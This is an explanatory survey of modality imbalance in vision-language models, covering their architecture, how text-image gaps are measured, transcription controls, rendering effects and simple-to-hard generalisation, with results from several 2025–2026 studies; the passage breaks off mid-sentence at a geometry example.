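# Modality imbalance in vision-language models and generalisation from simple to complex visual reasoning

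## How vision-language models work and what modality imbalance means

A vision-language model (VLM) combines a language model with an image encoder, so it can take images and text as input and answer in text. Modality imbalance means that such a model learns from or reasons over one form of input (a modality) better than another, or relies on it more. For example, in *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning*, Park, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) trained models to start at one cell of a table and read out every number, row by row, up to another cell. Some models received the table as LaTeX code (typesetting markup), and others received a picture of it. After training on paths of 5 to 10 cells, the models trained on code reached 80% accuracy on paths of 25 to 30 cells, while those trained on pictures reached 20%.

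The task was the same in both cases, but the form of the table differed, and so did what the model had learned to do.

### The parts of a VLM

Most current VLMs consist of an image encoder, an adapter and a language backbone. The image encoder is a neural network that divides the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what is there. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) uses images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 256 vectors per image.

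The adapter then converts these vectors into the format that the language model works with. It is usually small. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, use a typical one with two layers:

$$\tilde{Z} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{GELU}(W_{\text{in}} Z)$$

Here $Z$ holds the encoder's vectors, the adapter learns the two $W$ matrices, and GELU is a fixed non-linear function applied between them. Some adapters also shorten the sequence. The one in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

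The language backbone is an ordinary large language model. It represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector, called an embedding. The converted image vectors join this sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL they enter the model's context like the embedding of any other token. The image vectors and text embeddings then pass through the same layers, and the backbone writes its answer one token at a time.

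The backbone is by far the largest part, and it is already trained when the image encoder is attached. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes an image encoder of 1.8 billion parameters attached to Qwen3-8B, a trained text model of about 8 billion. Qwen2.5-VL began from the trained weights of the text model Qwen2.5, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Park and colleagues built their own VLM from Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct and two image encoders. They first trained only the adapter, on 595,000 examples, and then trained all the weights together on 1.8 million examples of instructions and answers.

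This order of events is the main reason to think that most of a VLM's reasoning skill comes from text. The backbone learned arithmetic, logic and multi-step argument from text before it processed any images, and later training had to connect pictures to those skills. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, suggest that this connection can be partial. Training may bring the vectors for a picture of an equation close enough in meaning for the model to recognise the equation, yet the picture may still not trigger the reasoning that the same equation would trigger as text.

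Some VLMs use a different design. Gemma 4 has no separate encoder and feeds each patch into the backbone through a single linear projection. Other models keep image vectors out of the token sequence and inject them into the backbone's intermediate layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained standard and injection designs on the same data. The better injection design came close to the standard one overall but fell well behind on video and on reading text in images. They attribute these shortfalls to the injected image vectors never interacting with one another inside the backbone.

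Training methods are changing too. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video, which weakens the argument that the imbalance arises because models learn text first. But the imbalance may not go away. Lau and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, a later model in the series, on a set of graduate-level science questions, and it answered 73.9% correctly as text and 65.6% as images.

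### How these models train

Language models learn by predicting the next token. For an input $x$ and a target output of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the next-token loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

The loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further on example inputs paired with the outputs researchers want, adjusting its weights to lower this loss. When the model works straight from an image, Park and colleagues count only the solution tokens in the loss, so the model learns from the image but isn't trained to predict it.

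Their solutions include a chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. In the table task, the chain gives the row, column and value of each cell along the path, and the final answer repeats the list of numbers.

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model makes its own attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The method does not need worked solutions, and it works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics.

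### Three meanings of "modality gap"

Researchers use "modality imbalance" and "modality gap" for at least three different measurements, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

The text-image gap is a model's accuracy on problems given as text minus its accuracy on the same problems given as images, in percentage points. A model that solves 90% of a set as text and 75% as images has a gap of 15 points. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the modality gap, and its results suggest that it depends on the test as well as the model. Changing only the font changed accuracy by up to 38 points, and on questions about scientific papers, nearly every model did better from images of the pages than from the text.

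The measured imbalance also depends on what kind of image is compared with text. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces some of the words in a question with natural images of what they name, and accuracy falls. It falls much less when the images show the written words instead. A test can use either kind of image, but recognising a dog in a photograph and reading the word "dog" are different tasks.

Text reliance is a model's tendency to answer from the text when text and image are both present. For example, if a photograph of a blue car is captioned "a red car", a model that answers "red" when asked the colour of the car in the photograph has relied on the text. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) uses conflicts between image and text to measure which input 20 open models favour.

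A model could rely strongly on text and still have no text-image gap, because the gap is measured by giving the model one input at a time. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports something close to this. The models it tested could transcribe passages from images almost perfectly, but when pieces of evidence conflicted, they treated a passage in an image differently from the same passage in plain text.

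The third measurement is geometric. It comes from contrastive models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which have one encoder for images and one for text and no backbone that writes answers. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption towards the same direction and pushes mismatched pairs apart. One might expect images and captions to end up mixed together. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found them in two completely separate regions. They measured the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector,

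$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

where every vector has length 1. In CLIP this distance was 0.82, on a scale where 2 would put the averages at opposite ends of the sphere. Liang and colleagues trace the separation to the start of training: an untrained network squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, two networks produce two different cones, and contrastive training then keeps them apart. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, dispute this, since the separation appeared in their experiments even when they began without one. They blame captions, which mention only a fraction of what an image contains.

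The evidence on whether the separation is harmful is mixed. Liang and colleagues improved some of CLIP's results by widening it. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 contrastive models and found that wider separation correlated weakly with better performance, probably because larger models had both. After controlling for such factors, narrower separation looked better. But closing it after training, by deleting the dimensions responsible, made performance worse. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) suggests that the effect depends on the task, which could reconcile these results. Subtracting the average offset between images and text along one direction lowered image classification accuracy by about 2 points but improved searches over a mixed collection of images and text.

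In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) go further and treat features specific to one modality as useful. Their deletion test only weakly supports this. Removing the 426 CLIP features most tied to images lowered image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, but removing 426 random features lowered it almost as much, to 75.7%.

These experiments all test classification and matching rather than chains of reasoning. Evidence from inside language backbones is more relevant. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) finds that image and text vectors also occupy separate cones there, but that backbones with unchanged weights could still work with the images. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that most image vectors enter the backbone with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to their closest words (1 would mean the same direction),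 but that by the output layer the same positions often yield words that fit the patch. A backbone can evidently use vectors that start far from its vocabulary. For visual reasoning, modality imbalance means the text-image gap and text reliance, and separation in embedding space need not cause either.

### Simple-to-hard generalisation

A text-image gap is the difference between scores on the same problems presented as text and as images. To study how well learning in each modality extends to harder problems, Park and colleagues gave each of their tasks two levels, SIMPLE and HARD, which differ in the length or composition of the reasoning needed. Simple-to-hard (S2H) generalisation means solving HARD examples in a given modality after training on only SIMPLE examples in that modality. A model can therefore train on HARD text examples and still be tested fairly for S2H generalisation on images,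 as long as it has never trained on a HARD image.

One form of simple-to-complex generalisation is length generalisation, where the model must repeat familiar steps more times than in training. For example, it might have to read 28 cells of a table after training on 8, or add ten-digit numbers after training on three-digit ones. Researchers studied this in text-only language models for some years before studying it much in VLMs.

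The other form is recombination of known skills. Park and colleagues' Visual Analogy task consists of puzzles in which a logical relation, such as OR, governs one attribute of the shapes and lines in a row of pictures. For example, the training puzzles might apply OR to the type of shape and a progression to the colour of lines, but never OR to the colour of lines. A model could solve that new combination if it had learned "OR" and "line colour" as separate ideas, but not if it had learned only a list of familiar pairings. The actual HARD puzzles are stricter than this example, because the two worked examples and the question each involve a different attribute.

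Testing a model on problems harder than those it was trained on reveals more about its method than testing it on similar ones, because quite different methods can give the same answers to easy problems. Park and colleagues saw a model take a shortcut in an early version of their Grid Navigation task, which requires finding a path through a grid. After training on images with terse chains of thought, the model stepped towards the destination and ignored the obstacles. This usually gives the right answer on a nearly empty grid, but not on a crowded one.

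Small weaknesses also matter more on longer paths. If a model reads each cell correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it reads a whole path of $n$ cells correctly with probability $p^n$.

| Accuracy per cell | Path of 8 cells | Path of 28 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 75% |
| 95% | 66% | 24% |

A 4-point difference in accuracy per cell becomes 26 points on the short path and 51 on the long one. A low HARD score can therefore come from accumulated reading errors, even if the model has learned the procedure. But a constant error rate of that size would also lower scores on short paths, so a model that is nearly perfect on 8 cells and mostly wrong on 28 must be failing in some other way, perhaps by losing its place on paths longer than any it has practised.

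A HARD test can also be too easy to be useful. When Park and colleagues wrote out the full reasoning for the early grid task, models solved the harder grids almost perfectly from both text and images, regardless of how they had been trained. The researchers redesigned the task because there was no difference left to study.

### Origins of the idea

The idea that one modality can crowd out another predates today's VLMs. It developed between 2020 and 2023 in work on multimodal classifiers, which are networks trained jointly on several kinds of input to output a label. As Park and colleagues recount, these networks learn from their inputs at different speeds, and the final prediction can rely on whichever modality trained fastest and underuse the others. Researchers proposed a theory of "modality competition" in 2022 to explain this. To balance the learning speeds, Peng and colleagues (2022)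 adjusted the gradients, the signals used to update a network's weights, while Fan and colleagues (2023) guided the slow modality and restrained the fast one.

Park and colleagues consider these methods hard to replicate in VLMs built around an adapter, because the architecture and training pipeline are so different. The backbone of such a VLM has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so text is the stronger modality before joint training begins. There is also no separate text branch to slow down. The same layers process words and reason about the image, so holding them back would probably hurt both. Park and colleagues therefore try to use what a model learns from text to teach it to reason from images, without holding back the stronger modality.

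## Tests that give the same problem as text and as an image

The most direct way to measure a text-image gap is to give a trained model the same problem twice, once as text and once as an image. Researchers usually start from written problems with known answers. A program turns each problem into an image of black text on a white background, which replaces the text in the prompt. Both versions contain the same words, numbers and symbols, so a consistent difference in accuracy comes from the form of the input.

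When a model fails a geometry question on an ordinary visual benchmark, it may have misread the diagram, failed to recall a theorem or made an algebra mistake. The benchmark usually can't separate these causes because it has no text version of the question with exactly the same content.

### The transcription control

A model could score lower on the image version of a problem only because it misreads the print. Researchers check this by adding a third condition, in which the model transcribes the text in the image, then solves the problem from that transcription in a separate run without the image. If misreading causes the gap, the transcriptions will contain errors and accuracy will stay low. If accuracy rises to the level of the text version, the model could read and solve the problem but did worse when it worked directly from the image.

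Lau and colleagues ran all three conditions with four open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They write $\text{acc}^{t}$ for accuracy from text, $\text{acc}^{v}$ for accuracy from images and $\text{acc}^{ext}$ for accuracy from the model's own transcriptions, and split the gap into two parts:

$$\text{acc}^{t} - \text{acc}^{v} = (\text{acc}^{t} - \text{acc}^{ext}) + (\text{acc}^{ext} - \text{acc}^{v})$$

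The difference $\text{acc}^{t} - \text{acc}^{ext}$ is the perception part, which is the accuracy a model loses when its own copy replaces the original text. The difference $\text{acc}^{ext} - \text{acc}^{v}$ is the reasoning-access gap, which is the accuracy it loses by reasoning from the image instead of from its copy. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 75.53% from text, 76.40% from transcriptions and 70.87% from images:

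$$\underbrace{75.53 - 70.87}_{4.66} = \underbrace{(75.53 - 76.40)}_{-0.87} + \underbrace{(76.40 - 70.87)}_{5.53}$$

The perception part is slightly negative, at −0.87, because the model did a little better on its own copies than on the original text. Each figure averages three runs that differed by about half a point, so this is close to zero. The reasoning-access gap accounts for the whole loss, and the other three models show much the same pattern.

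| Model | Text | Own transcription | Image | Text-image gap | Perception part | Reasoning-access gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.07 | 44.73 | 37.27 | 7.80 | 0.34 | 7.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.87 | 52.93 | 39.93 | 10.94 | −2.06 | 13.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.80 | 64.80 | 58.27 | 5.53 | −1.00 | 6.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.53 | 76.40 | 70.87 | 4.66 | −0.87 | 5.53 |

Perception sometimes contributes to the gap. When Lau and colleagues printed the problems in a square layout, the gap widened for every model. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B it reached 15.80 points, of which perception accounted for 2.94.

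The split is calculated from only three scores and can be misleading. Sun and colleagues ran the same three conditions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 95.83% from text and 96.51% from images, but only 68.16% from its own transcriptions. The formula would give a perception loss of 27.67 points and a reasoning-access gap of −28.35 points, but the model plainly had no trouble with the images, so something in the two-stage procedure went wrong. The control is most informative when accuracy from transcriptions is close to accuracy from text, as it was on MATH-500.

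A good transcription also proves only that a model can read an image when copying is its whole task, and it might read less carefully when it also has to solve the problem. One way to test this is to ask for both in a single response. Lau and colleagues told four models to describe the image in detail and then solve the problem. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 39.93% to 52.13%, slightly above its score from text, but changed the other three models' scores by less than half a percentage point.

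When the prompt contained both the full text of the problem and its picture, all four models scored between 1.9 and 7.6 points lower than with the text alone. Adding the picture may have hurt performance, but it may not explain the whole loss, because the wording of the prompt also changed to introduce the text as a description of the image.

### Wrong answers after a correct transcription

Lau and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed the problem correctly for 92.36% of its wrong answers on images. They take this as a sign that most failures come from reasoning, though the full counts are less striking.

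| Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 images | Right answer | Wrong answer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcription | 351 | 133 | 27.5% |
| Faulty transcription | 5 | 11 | 68.8% |

Of the model's 144 wrong answers, 133 (92.36%) followed a correct transcription. The model transcribed 484 of all 500 problems correctly (96.8%). If transcription had no effect on the answers, about 96.8% of the wrong answers would follow a correct transcription, so we would expect a figure like 92.36% from any model that transcribes well but fails to solve some of the problems.

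The model also gets many of these problems wrong as text. It misses about 24% of MATH-500 as text, or roughly 118 of 484 problems. So about 118 of the 133 errors would probably have occurred without any gap, which leaves about 15 attributable to the image. The share also does not follow the size of the gap across models. It is 95.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a gap of 5.5 points, and 91.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with a gap of 10.9 points.

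Qwen3-VL-8B failed 27.5% of the problems it had transcribed correctly and 68.8% of those it had not. For the other three models, the rates were 41% to 59% after a correct transcription and 74% to 86% after a faulty one. Misreading a problem may therefore make failure more likely, but a problem full of dense notation is probably hard both to copy and to solve. Replacing the original text with Qwen3-VL-8B's own transcriptions, including the faulty ones, did not lower its overall accuracy. That comparison is much better evidence for a reasoning-access gap than the 92.36% figure.

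InternVL3.5-1B converted the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates with the correct angle of π/2 when given the problem as text. When given the image, it correctly placed the point on the positive y-axis but gave the angle as 0. Some failures are less serious. When asked from an image what power of 4 equals 8, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly worked out 3/2 but wrote $4^{3/2}$ as its final answer, which was marked wrong. Lau and colleagues count this as an example of failed reasoning, though the mistake is in how the answer was presented.

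### Do models skip the steps?

Sun and colleagues instead attribute the gap to models' tendency to skip the working and jump to an answer when given an image. They tested six open models and GPT-5.2 on seven benchmarks. For five of these, they turned plain text into images: GSM8K, school science questions (ARC), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), questions on 57 subjects (MMLU) and programming tasks (HumanEval). The other two contain questions about existing documents, namely scientific papers (QASPER) and Wikipedia passages (SQuAD).

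Each model received the problems in five ways. Three were all text, all image, and an image of the problem with instructions in text. In the other two, which were transcription controls, the model copied out the text and solved the problem, either in a single response or in separate runs. For the six open models, the researchers later added "Please think step-by-step" to the GSM8K images.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Text | Image | Transcribe and solve, one run | Transcribe and solve, two runs | Image with step-by-step cue |
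|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56 | 30.71 | 56.94 | 94.77 | 86.96 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01 | 42.53 | 73.92 | 87.87 | 70.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30 | 95.30 | 95.60 | 94.47 | 95.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07 | 94.92 | 66.41 | 96.13 | 95.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48 | 24.79 | 20.09 | 20.17 | 40.41 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79 | 8.11 | 75.89 | 55.12 | 73.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83 | 96.51 | 77.86 | 68.16 | not tested |

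Only two of the seven models have a large gap between their text and image scores. Three have none, and two did badly with both. The standard prompt asked models to put the final answer between tags and did not ask for any working. Pixtral-12B looks almost incapable of school mathematics until something prompts it to write more, which suggests that its low scores are largely due to the prompt.

The results for Qwen3-VL-8B support the explanation best. Its answers to GSM8K problems averaged 617 characters when the problem was given as text and 32 when it was given as an image. In one problem, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour over the whole trail. The problem asks how fast the hiker must walk the rest. Given the text, the model worked out that the hiker had one hour left for 6 miles and answered 6. Given the image, it wrote only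 the wrong answer, "12".

Sun and colleagues state that most models gave answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when problems were shown as images rather than text. Their detailed word counts cover two models on three of the text benchmarks. Only one of these six comparisons, Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, falls in that range, with a ratio of 33. In two others, the answers were longer for images. The effect is real, but it appears less general in these counts than the stated range implies.

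Lau and colleagues checked the same possibility and found responses of nearly equal length. On MATH-500, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 949 tokens when given text and 985 when given images, and the other three models wrote only slightly less from images than from text. The prompts differed, which could explain why the two findings on Qwen3-VL-8B seem to conflict. Lau and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning every time, so the model wrote out its steps in both conditions.

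Adding the step-by-step cue to the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's GSM8K score from 30.71% to 86.96%, so most of its 63-point gap came from skipping the working. The remaining 6.6-point gap from its text score is close to the 4.7 points that Lau and colleagues measured on harder problems with full working in both conditions. The comparison is rough because the runs with the cue also differed in rendering and decoding settings, but it suggests that the model often fails to start reasoning when the problem is an image and, separately, reasons slightly less well when it does start.

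InternVL3-8B fits the explanation poorly. On GSM8K, it wrote an average of 131 words from text and 142 from images, yet its accuracy was 35 points lower from images. On MMLU, it wrote about 5 words from text and 122 from images, and its accuracy fell from 59.83% to 33.93%. Sun and colleagues note that on MMLU it often copied out the question before answering, so a long answer may contain little reasoning. The same may be true on GSM8K. Equal lengths in Lau and colleagues' tests therefore do not prove equal reasoning, though their prompt asked for reasoning and did not mention copying.

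To find out which kinds of mistake account for the gap, Sun and colleagues sorted 5,245 wrong answers into categories. GPT-5.2 proposed the labels, and people reviewed every change to the list. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors from images and 11.1% of those from text, while the shares for faulty reasoning and wrong facts were nearly the same in both. They conclude that images suppress the models' working but leave their knowledge and logic intact.

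This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The rise in calculation errors was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared text and images within the same model and benchmark. An error type's share of all errors can also stay the same while its number rises. If a model makes twice as many errors and the same fraction are reasoning errors, it has made twice as many reasoning errors. The cue is better evidence because it changed the model's behaviour and accuracy rose with it. Sun and colleagues describe their case as partly correlational and accept that other mechanisms could contribute.

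### Fonts, layouts and real documents

The gap depends heavily on how the text is printed. The 38-point swing mentioned earlier comes from a comparison of four styles: a standard font, the same font in inverted colours, a typewriter-like font and imitation handwriting. Of 60 comparisons with the standard style, 38 showed a statistically significant difference. Only handwriting lowered accuracy on average, so the standard style was not the most favourable one.

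Sun and colleagues found that models rarely misread handwriting. When Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B only transcribed handwritten questions, they got between 0.9% and 6.1% of the words wrong, and questions with more misread words were not significantly more likely to receive a wrong answer. Each check used only 50 questions, so it could easily miss cases where a single misread number ruined a solution.

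Layout and colour can also interact. Lau and colleagues rendered MATH-500 in four ways and repeated the transcription control for each. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from transcriptions hardly changed, but its accuracy from images was more than 8 points lower with the worst rendering than with the best.

| Qwen3-VL-8B on MATH-500 (75.53% from text) | Own transcription | Image | Text-image gap |
|---|---|---|---|
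| Black on white | 76.40 | 70.87 | 4.66 |
| White on black | 75.27 | 70.20 | 5.33 |
| Black on white, square | 75.53 | 68.60 | 6.93 |
| White on black, square | 74.00 | 62.40 | 13.13 |

No single rendering is worst for every model. The two smallest models in the same experiment did about 5 points better on white-on-black squares than on black-on-white ones. A published gap therefore depends on both the model and the rendering, and rendering alone can explain differences of a few points between studies.

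Font size and image resolution also affect accuracy. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark is described below, found that accuracy was lowest with 9-point text and highest with 32- to 48-point text. At 64 points it levelled off or fell slightly, probably because long questions wrapped over too many lines. Sun and colleagues found that halving the resolution of their images did little harm to most models' accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply at lower resolutions.

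Some of these results fit the idea that models struggle with images unlike those in their training data. Sun and colleagues propose this as the reason the gap reverses on scientific papers, since models have seen many real pages. Results in their appendix make that explanation doubtful. On QASPER, GPT-5.2 scored 51.92% from text, 77.25% from images of the real pages, and about 71% from plain renderings of the same text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 37.71%, 76.14% and about 71%, respectively. The familiar look of the pages can explain only about 5 or 6 points of the improvement, and the rest seems to come from unusually poor performance on very long text input.

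On SQuAD, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.0% when given the passage as text, 95.5% when given it as a rendered image, and 84.5% when given a screenshot of the Wikipedia page. The screenshots are an imperfect match for the text because the live page may differ from the passage in the dataset and some screenshots cut off content. The comparison also covers only 100 questions. Real documents make the test more realistic, but they make it harder to guarantee that both versions contain the same information.

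### Questions that come with pictures

People often ask a written question about a photograph or diagram. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it matters if the question is given as text or as an image of the text. Of its 1,500 questions, drawn from four existing benchmarks, 1,000 come with a picture, which is the same in both versions, and 500 test only knowledge and have no picture. A VLM checked that the code and formulas in the text images matched the originals, and people reviewed the doubtful cases.

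Almost all of the more than 30 models did worse when the question was an image, but the losses ranged widely.

| Model | Question as text | Question as image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 79.6 | 75.5 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 71.9 | 58.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 66.7 | 50.8 | 15.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9 | 61.6 | 0.3 |
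| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.1 | 52.3 | 6.7 |

Being larger does little to reduce a model's loss. InternVL3.5 with 241 billion parameters lost more than its 8-billion version, which lost 9.1 points, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost almost nothing. Models seem to lose less when a picture accompanies the question. Across 18 models, the average gap was 10.5 points on questions with a picture and 15.2 on those without. Liu and colleagues suggest that the picture narrows down the plausible answers, so a model can recover from a poor reading of the question. However, the two groups contain different questions, so subject matter may also affect the gap.

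Two studies found very different gaps for GPT-5.2. Liu and colleagues found that its score on their questions without a picture, which come from MMLU, fell from 83.2% as text to 70.2% as images. Sun and colleagues tested it on the whole of MMLU, where its score fell by only 1.4 points, from 92.33% to 90.93%. The selection of questions differs, but the 9-point difference in the text scores suggests that the settings did too, perhaps including how much the model reasoned before it answered. A gap reported for a commercial model can therefore depend on how the testers ran the model.

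Liu and colleagues also ran a version of the transcription control in which separate text-recognition software did the copying. With the best program, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 56.0%, between its 52.3% from images and its 59.1% from text. InternVL3.5-8B reached 56.9%, between 50.2% and 59.3%. The improvement over the image scores, of 3.7 and 6.7 points, is the part that resembles a reasoning-access gap. The remaining shortfall from the text scores must come from errors or lost formatting in the software's copy, because the question reaches the model as ordinary text. Liu and colleagues argue instead that it reveals a deeper mismatch between pixels and words. An older program, Tesseract, left both models far below their scores from images.

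All these tests use pictures of words, whereas *TokenSwap* replaces some words in a question with pictures of the things they name. A Gemini model picked out words in MMLU questions that could be pictured, such as "cards" or "gas tank", and an image generator drew them. Several filters then removed weak replacements. A question stayed only if the Gemini model answered it correctly as written, failed when the chosen words were removed, and succeeded when captions of the pictures replaced them. This left 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. When two people picked the intended concept from a list, they were right 92% and 89% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

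All 42 models did worse with the pictures, losing 19.6 points on average, with a range from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than a point, so the extra length of the input does not explain the loss. The loss was much smaller with images of the written words, which suggests that most of the difficulty lies in recognising what a picture is meant to represent. The filters may inflate the gap slightly, since they tend to keep questions that a similar model can answer as text, although rebuilding the set with a different filtering model left the ranking of nine models unchanged.

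Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, against 25.5 for the others. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not reliably reduce the gap between text and image, which grew by about 3 points for one size of Qwen3-VL and shrank by a similar amount for another, so skipped steps may not explain the failures. Reasoning models may do better because of their training, or because they tend to be newer and stronger in general. Ten times as much training compute was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller.

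In *CrossMath*, Xu, Wang and colleagues introduce another benchmark for controlled comparisons of text and images and also conclude that VLMs have a reasoning gap between the two.

### Harder problems and newer models

If images weaken reasoning, we might expect the gap to be larger on problems that require more reasoning. Results from the most recent models in these tests seem to support this. Lau and colleagues compared three models from 2026 on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found an average gap of 2.5 points on the mathematics and 7.5 on the science.

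| Model | Problems | Text | Image | Gap in points | Rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | MATH-500 | 96.7 | 94.0 | 2.7 | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | GPQA Diamond | 76.1 | 66.0 | 10.1 | 42% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | MATH-500 | 97.0 | 94.2 | 2.8 | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPQA Diamond | 73.9 | 65.6 | 8.3 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | MATH-500 | 95.9 | 93.8 | 2.1 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPQA Diamond | 82.0 | 77.8 | 4.2 | 23% |

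The last column shows the opposite pattern. These models solve nearly all of MATH-500, and most of its problems are so easy for them that a slightly harder format seldom changes the outcome. Yet the number of wrong answers almost doubled for two of the three models when the problems were given as images. On GPQA Diamond, it rose by less than 50%. The odds of a right answer, which are less affected by scores being close to 100%, fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.0 on MATH-500 and 1.3 to 1.6 on GPQA Diamond. Whether the gap widens on the harder set therefore depends on how it is measured.

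The two sets also differ in subject and notation, and Lau and colleagues report no transcription control for these three models. Some of the loss on GPQA Diamond could therefore come from the models misreading formulas.

Comparing ARC with GPQA is fairer because both consist of multiple-choice science questions, ARC at school level and GPQA at graduate level. In Sun and colleagues' results, the gap was larger on GPQA for four models and larger on ARC for three. Qwen3-VL-8B's gap was 0.7 points on ARC and 8.7 on GPQA, while Pixtral-12B's was 22.9 on ARC and 4.0 on GPQA. The study's largest gap between pure text and pure image was on GSM8K, where the mathematics is easy but needs several written steps.

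Results on other test sets are just as uneven. Lau and colleagues also tested BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B scored about the same on it as on MATH-500 when the problems were given as text, but lost only 1.4 points when they were given as images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 10.4 points, nearly twice its loss on MATH-500. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on perception questions and 9.4 on reasoning questions, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 2.0 and 0.3. Paired tests on existing benchmarks therefore do not establish that the gap generally grows with difficulty. Testing this would require problems of one kind at graded levels of difficulty, such as the SIMPLE and HARD versions that Park and colleagues built.

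The gap on printed text is now small in some of the strongest current models but has not closed. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in these tests (July 2026), still lost 4.2 points on GPQA Diamond. Older results overstate the gap to expect from a good model today. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had a 63-point gap, is a small model and was given a prompt that did not ask it to show its working. However, newer models are not always more robust. GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 points in Liu and colleagues' tests.

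### Printed words and diagrams

An image of printed text can be transcribed without losing anything needed for the answer, because the facts are already in words and have a reading order. Describing a geometry diagram means choosing which lengths, angles and positions to mention, so a model that fails after describing one may have left out something it needed. The transcription control therefore separates perception from reasoning less cleanly for diagrams. A small gap between text and image accuracy on printed text also does not guarantee a small gap on diagrams.

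There is some direct evidence that different kinds of image give different results. *TokenSwap* compares its scores with those from SEAM, a paired benchmark based on structured symbolic notations, for the eight models tested on both. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.81 for text and 0.91 for images. But the gap between a model's text and image scores on one benchmark did not predict its gap on the other (correlation −0.03). Eight models are too few to settle the matter.

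Paired tests also evaluate models that are already trained. InternVL3-8B scored 35 points lower on GSM8K when the problems were images instead of text, while its successor, InternVL3.5-8B, scored no lower. The developers changed several things between the two versions, and the scores cannot show which change closed the gap. Nor can they show whether either model would learn a new skill as well from pictures as from text, or whether a skill learned on easy pictures would carry over to difficult ones. Answering those questions requires control over what the model trains on.

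## Tests of which input a model relies on when it has both

In everyday use, a VLM usually receives an image and text together, so a test that supplies only one at a time cannot show which the model would rely on when it has both. Researchers measure text reliance in three main ways. Some delete from the text whatever the image also shows and record how far accuracy falls. Others make the text and the image contradict each other and record which one the answer follows. A third approach keeps the image and rewrites the question so that its wording reveals less about the answer.

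### Removing text that repeats the image

Geometry suits the deletion test because a written problem often repeats what its diagram shows. In an example from Yao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs*, the diagram is a triangle labelled with its measurements. The full text repeats them: the angle at C is a right angle, AC is 24, BC is x, AB is y, and the angle at B is 30°. The task is to find y. AC lies opposite the 30° angle and AB is the longest side, so

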